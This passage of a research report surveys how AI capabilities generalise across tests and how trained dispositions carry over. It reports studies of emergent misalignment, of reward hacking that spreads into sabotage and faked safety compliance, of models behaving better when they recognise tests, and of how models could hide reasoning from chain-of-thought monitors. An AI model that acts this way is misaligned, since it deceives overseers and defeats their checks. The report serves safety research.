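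This is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules within a prompt. How far the ability extends depends partly on what it was trained on. The official leaderboard is meant for models not specially prepared for the games, but outsiders cannot check what a developer has trained on, and the format had been public for about six months. In the regression experiments described earlier, networks trained on enough tasks could also solve new ones of the same family. Training on thousands of invented grid games could likewise teach a model to learn new grid games, which is much more than memorisation, without making it better at learning anything else.

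The comparison with people also leaves out computation at answer time, because the score counts actions in the game but not the reasoning between them. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. So Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its reasoning cost far more. Counting actions is the right way to test whether a model can learn from few examples, but a claim that it learns as efficiently as a person would also have to include the cost of its reasoning.

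Extended reasoning also helps most when the model can check its ideas. In these games, the same action in the same position always has the same result, so a wrong theory soon leads to a wrong prediction. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued in March that reasoning models do well where the base model knows the subject and exact feedback is available. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack.

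## Correlated scores and longer tasks across released models

Researchers can also collect the published scores of many models and check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. These comparisons include far more models than any series of models trained at different sizes, and some include the strongest models. However, the researchers have no control over how developers trained the models.

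### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying quantity to explain it. The same statistics work for models. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Coding | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 10 | −2.3 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 30 | −0.3 |
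| C | 60 | 55 | 70 | 0.8 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 50 | 1.8 |

Rescaling each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 keeps mathematics from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out. The correlations are 0.8 between mathematics and each of the other tests, and 0.4 between knowledge and coding. The last column is the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that separates the models most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the other tests.

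These sums have a variance of 2.35, out of a total variance of 3 for the three rescaled tests, so a single number accounts for 78% of the differences between the models. The share would be 33% if the tests were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. A second number, the contrast between knowledge and coding, accounts for another 20%.

This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is closely related but excludes the variation unique to each test, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable. Even in random scores, some weighted sum captures the most variation, so researchers usually count a factor as real only if it captures more than it would in random data.

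A strong general factor says nothing about how able the models are. It means only that their scores rise and fall together.

### The size of the factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The scores came from 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Many of the models were near-copies of each other, so the researchers removed the most similar ones and reported results for 591.

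*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both found a strong general factor in models' test scores. The first reports that the factor accounts for about 66% of the variance, and the second reports an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In people, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on the factor, but the correlation was about 0.6, so size leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in the factor unexplained.

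Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 tests, four of which imitated paid professional work or the use of software tools. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance across 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

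Some analyses find more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and Zhu cites another study that found eight. The number depends partly on the rule used to decide how many factors to keep.

How closely scores correlate also depends on the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a factor drawn from text-based tests may not extend to pictures.

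### Why scores would rise together anyway

Krakauer lists several reasons why models' scores would be correlated even without a shared ability. The simplest is that later models are better at everything. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models from the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If the average on both tests rises from 30 one year to 70 the next, the correlation is 0.8 when models from both years are pooled.

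Researchers can remove this trend by measuring how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A dominant factor remained in both studies. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models do better partly because they are more capable.

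Two other problems remain after adjusting for date. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so their models may share strengths and gaps. Developers also target the same well-known tests. A company that prepares training data well will probably do so for mathematics, coding and science, and its models will then score well on all three even if training in one does not improve the others.

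Correlated scores are therefore weak evidence of cross-task generalisation. The transfer experiments described earlier test it directly, and their results were much less uniform than a single dominant factor would suggest. For example, mathematical training barely helped with zebra puzzles.

### Separating model size from capability

The general factor might also just reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using open models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance, and parameter count accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor.

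Kearns then predicted each score from parameter count and kept only the difference between the actual score and the prediction. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that were unusually good for their size on one task still tended to be unusually good on others.

Some of this remaining correlation may also come from scale, because Kearns removed the effect of parameters but not of training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text as another model of the same size will probably do better on nearly every task.

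Kearns also proposed a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities. In this model, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the split to separating size from capability, but a version without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. Both versions assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows, whereas the original analysis assumed a straight line, so the change of curve seems to explain the split. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the first factor stronger, so the effect of such a change is hard to predict.

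### The claim that the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all building larger models of a similar kind, and weakened as they began to specialise and train reasoning models. The table shows the first component's share of the variance on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
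| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few. With the seven models of the third period, randomly shuffled scores reached 64% in one trial out of 20, and with four models they would do so more often. The data from the last period are therefore compatible with a weaker factor, an unchanged one or none.

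The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is also based on few models, and specialisation is only one possible cause. By 2024, leading models were close to the maximum score on some of these tests, so the remaining differences were small and partly noise, which lowers correlations. Zhu's snapshot from July 2026 is better evidence about recent models because it includes more of them and harder tests. Its first component still captured 79%.

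### Predicting scores from a few dimensions

A few shared dimensions are useful for forecasting even if nobody knows what causes them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined about 100 public models from different families into one scaling law. In its simplest form, with a single dimension, the capability $S$ of a model is

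$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f,$$

where $C$ is training compute and the constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. The score on each test then follows an S-shaped curve in $S$. Suppose one family needs ten times as much compute as another to reach the same $S$. Once it has reached that level, the formula predicts the same test scores for both.

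Ruan and colleagues report that several abilities described as emergent follow smooth curves of this kind and are predictable from small models. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions.

Zhu's results support the idea that a few numbers can summarise much of a model's performance across tests. A model's average on the other 11 tests accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores on the four work-related tests, and three factors accounted for 81%. Kearns, however, argues that principal components mostly measure scale and also pick up noise in the particular tests. Kearns's own capability estimates predicted left-out tasks more accurately.

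These forecasts assume that future models will resemble past ones. If a developer trained a model heavily on one kind of task, its score on that task could rise without its scores on other tasks rising too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks progress over time by assuming that models' abilities vary along a single dimension. Its Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. The index can therefore compare models with few tests in common, such as GPT-4 and its successors, whose developers no longer report results on many older tests.

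| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has roughly held.

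The index's units have no meaning outside it, so 15 points in 2026 may not be worth the same to a user as 15 points in 2023. The index is also built on the assumption of a single dimension, so it cannot show whether models are becoming more specialised.

### Reliability per step and the length of tasks

Test scores also say little about how long a model can work before something goes wrong. As in the exact-match example, a task of $n$ independent steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right. Setting this equal to one half gives the longest task that the model completes half the time:

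$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length that it completes 80% of the time.

| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9% can complete tasks ten times as long, though the improvement would look tiny on a test of single steps.

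Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then named some of the words at each turn and asked for a running total of the corresponding numbers. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so the experiment tested only whether they could keep executing simple steps. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost always correct on a single turn.

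However, the steps were not independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record, models made more new errors, and increasing model size did not solve this. Models trained to reason before each answer were much less affected.

Assuming independent errors can also underestimate how long a task a model can complete, because the model may notice and correct its mistakes. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Real tasks also contain steps of very different difficulty, and a single hard step may decide the outcome.

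### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results,

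$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, since the chance of success is one half when $t = h$. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish such a task in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

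In METR's January 2026 data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, or 3.6-fold growth a year, and about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, or 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates of the doubling time fall between the two, at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

Horizons for reliable work are much shorter. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. A constant risk of failure per minute would give a ratio of 3.1, as in the table of steps. One likely reason for the larger ratio is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model may nearly always complete some one-hour tasks and nearly always fail others, so its average success rate falls more gradually with length than it would if tasks of the same length were equally difficult.

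METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them take people that long. If $b = 1$ and METR has ten tasks of about 16 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete five of them. A model with a 32-hour horizon should complete between six and seven, and one with a 64-hour horizon should complete eight. One or two lucky successes could therefore double the estimate. Without longer tasks, METR cannot tell whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down among the strongest models.

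The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Most of METR's tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and a model with a 12-hour horizon on them may do much worse on 12 hours of work with vague instructions. The figures are also for models that can write out their reasoning, and models manage much shorter tasks when they can't.

### Improvement during long runs

On a long task, a model can also learn from its own attempts. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures this with 134 tasks in areas such as science, software engineering, formal mathematics and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. An agent works for at least 12 hours, tests its ideas and submits versions of its work for scoring. Its weights do not change, so anything it learns has to stay in its context or in saved files.

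Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed nearly the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with time in place of compute. The fit has an $R^2$ of at least 0.997 for all five models, which is less remarkable than it sounds because a best score can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

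Scores could also rise because more attempts give more chances to get lucky. To check this, the researchers compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. One continuous run reached an average of 43.0 points, while the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, reached 36.1. Experience therefore added about 7 points beyond the gain from repeated attempts.

Such gains built up in one run where GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, yet the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent kept its best version and could discard failed changes. The formula $p^n$ does not describe this kind of work, because most failures only waste time.

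ByteDance Seed also compared models released since September 2025 on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same. The number of points gained in two hours doubled roughly every three months. This is the most direct evidence that newer models learn faster from experience within a task, although it covers less than a year and few tasks. Newer models might also know more techniques to try after a failed attempt, even when their first attempts score about the same as those of older models.

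### What changed besides pretraining

The index, the horizons and the learning speeds have all risen while developers trained larger models on more data, but developers also improved many other things over the same years. They often don't publish parameter counts or training compute for their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead of size. For the 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for both compute and date weakened the general factor no more than adjusting for date alone, probably because later models also tend to be larger. Statistics like these cannot separate the effect of size from that of release date.

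Reinforcement learning is one alternative explanation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, a few months after progress sped up by Epoch AI's estimate. The timing fits only roughly, and timing alone would not show that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up.

Computation at answer time and the software around a model also raise scores, as GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could keep a million tokens of context instead of 200,000. On the full benchmark it led GPT-5.5, which had the shorter context, by only 2.9 points, so the difference in context could account for the whole lead.

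Ruan and colleagues' formula linking capability to training compute needs separate constants for each model family. Families differ in their data and training methods, so two models with the same training compute can have quite different capabilities.

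## How trained behaviour carries over, and its bearing on safety

All the evidence so far concerns what models can do. Their safety also depends on their dispositions, meaning what they tend to do when they have a choice, for example whether they admit that a task has failed or hide it. Developers can train a disposition only in a limited set of situations, so it matters whether it carries over to others. Much of the evidence on this comes from researchers who trained models to behave badly in one narrow way and then checked what else had changed.

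### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take control. Researchers call such answers misaligned, and Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. (Here "emergent" refers to the spread from a narrow task, not to an ability that appears with size.)

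The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the response implies about its writer, who could be supplying an example for a lesson or quietly sabotaging a customer.

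Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. For health advice, the effect appeared even when only a quarter of the answers in the dataset were wrong.

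The fine-tuning examples came from a model that had been prompted to answer badly, so GPT-4o might have picked up malice from many small cues in the text. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. The reward was a single number, which can't carry such cues. o3-mini still became misaligned, so the disposition must be easy for a model to reach from its state before this training.

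### Where the disposition comes from

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

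They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. Strengthening a villain makes bad car advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes lies and threats more probable. The fine-tuning data fit the narrow rule "give bad car advice" and the broader rule "be a villain" equally well, just as the letter puzzles described earlier fitted two rules.

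Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant internal pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, so the pattern cannot be a by-product of that training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning apparently selects a character the model has already learned, much as examples in a prompt often select a task it has already learned.

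It is uncertain how stable the change is. Wang and colleagues used only 120 examples of secure code to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and about as many examples of correct health advice removed nearly all of it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also observed very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. The original effect was also sensitive to minor details of the training data.

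### Model size and misalignment

If larger models generalise abilities more widely, they might also generalise bad dispositions more widely. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code, twice with different random seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model graded the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored.

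| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671 billion | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 1.0 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 30 billion | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.0 |

GPT-4o lost 2.4 points. The researchers classified the other seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, as unaffected. The correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67 across all 13 models.

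That correlation rests on a few very large models from different families, so it is much weaker evidence than a size series. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, but the one trained further after pretraining lost about twice as many points as the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models which started out better aligned lost more, even after they adjusted for size.

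They suggest a threshold of about 200 billion parameters, but it can hardly be general. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, though the larger ones were still more misaligned than the smaller ones. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters. The threshold depends on the training data, as does the one for written reasoning steps.

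Other comparisons disagree about the effect of size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with one training run for each combination. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) used a series of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and repeatedly trained each on its own output. Compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models, by about 65 points in the largest, partly because the smaller models complied more often to begin with. The researchers also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues in the prompt, which strengthens the training signal. If so, the responsiveness that makes larger models better few-shot learners also makes them easier to misalign. But this training differs from fine-tuning on bad code, so the result may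 not apply there.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by stopping training early. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly rises as the loss on the training data falls. The two results are compatible because loss can keep falling after the task score has levelled off. Early stopping worked poorly for medical advice, where misalignment on the sentence test appeared along with the trained behaviour.

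### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Many developers reward cheating by accident, though few would train a model on sabotaged code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model can learn reward hacking, which means passing the automated check without solving the task, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into its code.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether such cheating spreads to other behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating the reward and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When asked to help write code for the safety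 study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when programming, so the good behaviour carried over less widely than the bad behaviour had.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. The model still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour, whereas strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. Giving permission in this way is called inoculation prompting, and it resembles the educational framing of insecure code. A model that cheats despite a warning is acting like a character who breaks rules, but with permission it is following instructions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that a prompt asking for the behaviour already makes it more likely, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's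 general disposition.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was rewarded. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat and stayed low in runs where it never did. With inoculation prompting, models cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had not learned to cheat.

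They also tried to give the model the same permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs are evidently a poor guide to how later training will change it.

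Not every experiment produced such a broad change. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main set of questions, but it more often removed safety checks and claimed results from tools it could not use. The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) report that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. They also report that it gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning and leaves the unwanted trait latent in the model.

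Developers can also remove the opportunities to cheat. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which cites the Anthropic study, reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training environments during a single run. Some environments leaked the answers, and others contained tasks that were impossible as written.

The problem has since appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to hack rewards. The version they started from never made unauthorised attacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the incidents. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment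 this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Transfer that developers want

Good behaviour can carry over too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used these for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Very few of the training prompts involved code or languages other than English, but InstructGPT often followed instructions involving either.

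For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation, although it was not quite right.

This evidence is thin because Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. The model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the training mainly made an existing ability easier to use, as instruction tuning did in other models.

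InstructGPT's tendency to follow instructions carried over even to harmful requests. When told to be respectful, it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, but when told to be toxic, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3. The safety of this tendency therefore depends on the instructions the model is given.

Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue goals against their developers' wishes, and tested them in kinds of situations left out of the training. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes such results hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 70%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 3%, even though the model would behave no better in real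 use.

A model that recognises a test usually looks better than it is. Test recognition therefore weakens evidence that good dispositions carry over more than evidence that bad ones do.

### Hazardous skills that nobody targeted

If abilities carry over between tasks, general training could produce dangerous skills that developers did not intend to teach. The most discussed example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks. In controlled tests, with network access and explicit instructions to attack, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, calls the model's ability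 to turn software flaws into working attacks a step-change over earlier models.

These tests measure the skill but cannot show where it came from. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is plausible because someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. It also fits the transfer experiments, in which coding scores often rose after training in other domains.

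*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. Cyberattacks would suit this method because a program can check whether they worked. The post presents this as a suspicion, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. That could mean general progress produces the skill in any strong model, or that both companies trained for it.

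The two explanations call for different precautions. A developer could avoid a skill that comes only from direct training by leaving out that training. If the skill comes from better programming in general, the developer would have to give up some programming ability as well, or limit who can use the model. The case of Mythos Preview does not show which explanation is right, so it makes sense to test for hazardous skills whatever the training was meant to teach.

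### Tests that understate what a model can do

Such a test can also miss a skill the model has. GPT-3 usually failed to follow French instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues got it to do so with a better prompt. The largest PaLM model scored 18% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 57% when it wrote out its steps. A developer who had set a warning level of 30% and tested only direct answers would have judged the model safe.

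Testing a model without written reasoning steps can understate its ability, and this error can grow with model size. Written steps helped the largest PaLM model more than the next largest, so a test without them would have understated the larger model's ability by more, and understated the progress between the two. A low score also gives little assurance about the next model, since some skills appear at thresholds of scale that are hard to predict.

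Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with skill that came from the examples, tuning or supporting software they gave it, as with the game-playing software that contained its makers' own advice. A model that succeeds only after training on thousands of worked attacks may have learned the skill from that training. Researchers who want to know what skills a model already has should give it as little help as possible beyond a clear task, room to write and a few examples. If they want to know what a determined user could achieve with it, they should include any help such a user could supply.

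Tests of disposition can also understate how much a model's behaviour has changed. The o3-mini version that had learned to cheat gave no misaligned answers on the main questions, but its deception showed up in tests designed to find it, and only there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that a low overall rate can hide a large change in a particular behaviour.

### When written steps are informative

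Developers can also look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that this works for two reasons. A model needs to write out steps on hard tasks because it cannot do all the reasoning in one forward pass, and models tend to write down what they are doing even on easier tasks.

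The argument from necessity is the stronger of the two. If a harmful plan requires more dependent steps than a model can perform in one forward pass, the model must write out some of the plan. People can usually understand what it writes, because models learn in pretraining to use words as people do.

A model's written reasoning steps can be informative even when it could do the task without them. Models that exploit flaws in their tests sometimes write "Let's hack", and when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. But there is more reason to trust steps that look harmless when the model needs to write them to do the task.

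Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning steps never raises a false alarm. If the task forces the model to write out its plan and the monitor catches 95% of the bad runs, only 0.6% of the runs it doesn't flag are bad. If the model can misbehave without writing about it, the monitor might catch only 25%, which is about how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used. Then 7.7% of the unflagged runs are bad, only a little below the original 10%.

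Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks. A model could also write out only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. As models become able to do more in a single forward pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. This change has been slow so far, judging by the modest growth in opaque serial depth and in scores on two-hop questions answered without written steps.

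Developers could lose this safeguard sooner through the way they train and design models. More reinforcement learning on final answers may make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. If developers reward reasoning for looking safe, models may learn to leave out the parts that look unsafe. New designs could let a model reason in internal numbers without writing any text. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure how readable and revealing the written steps are, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. They do not think developers should always protect readable steps, since directly training the reasoning might sometimes make models safer.
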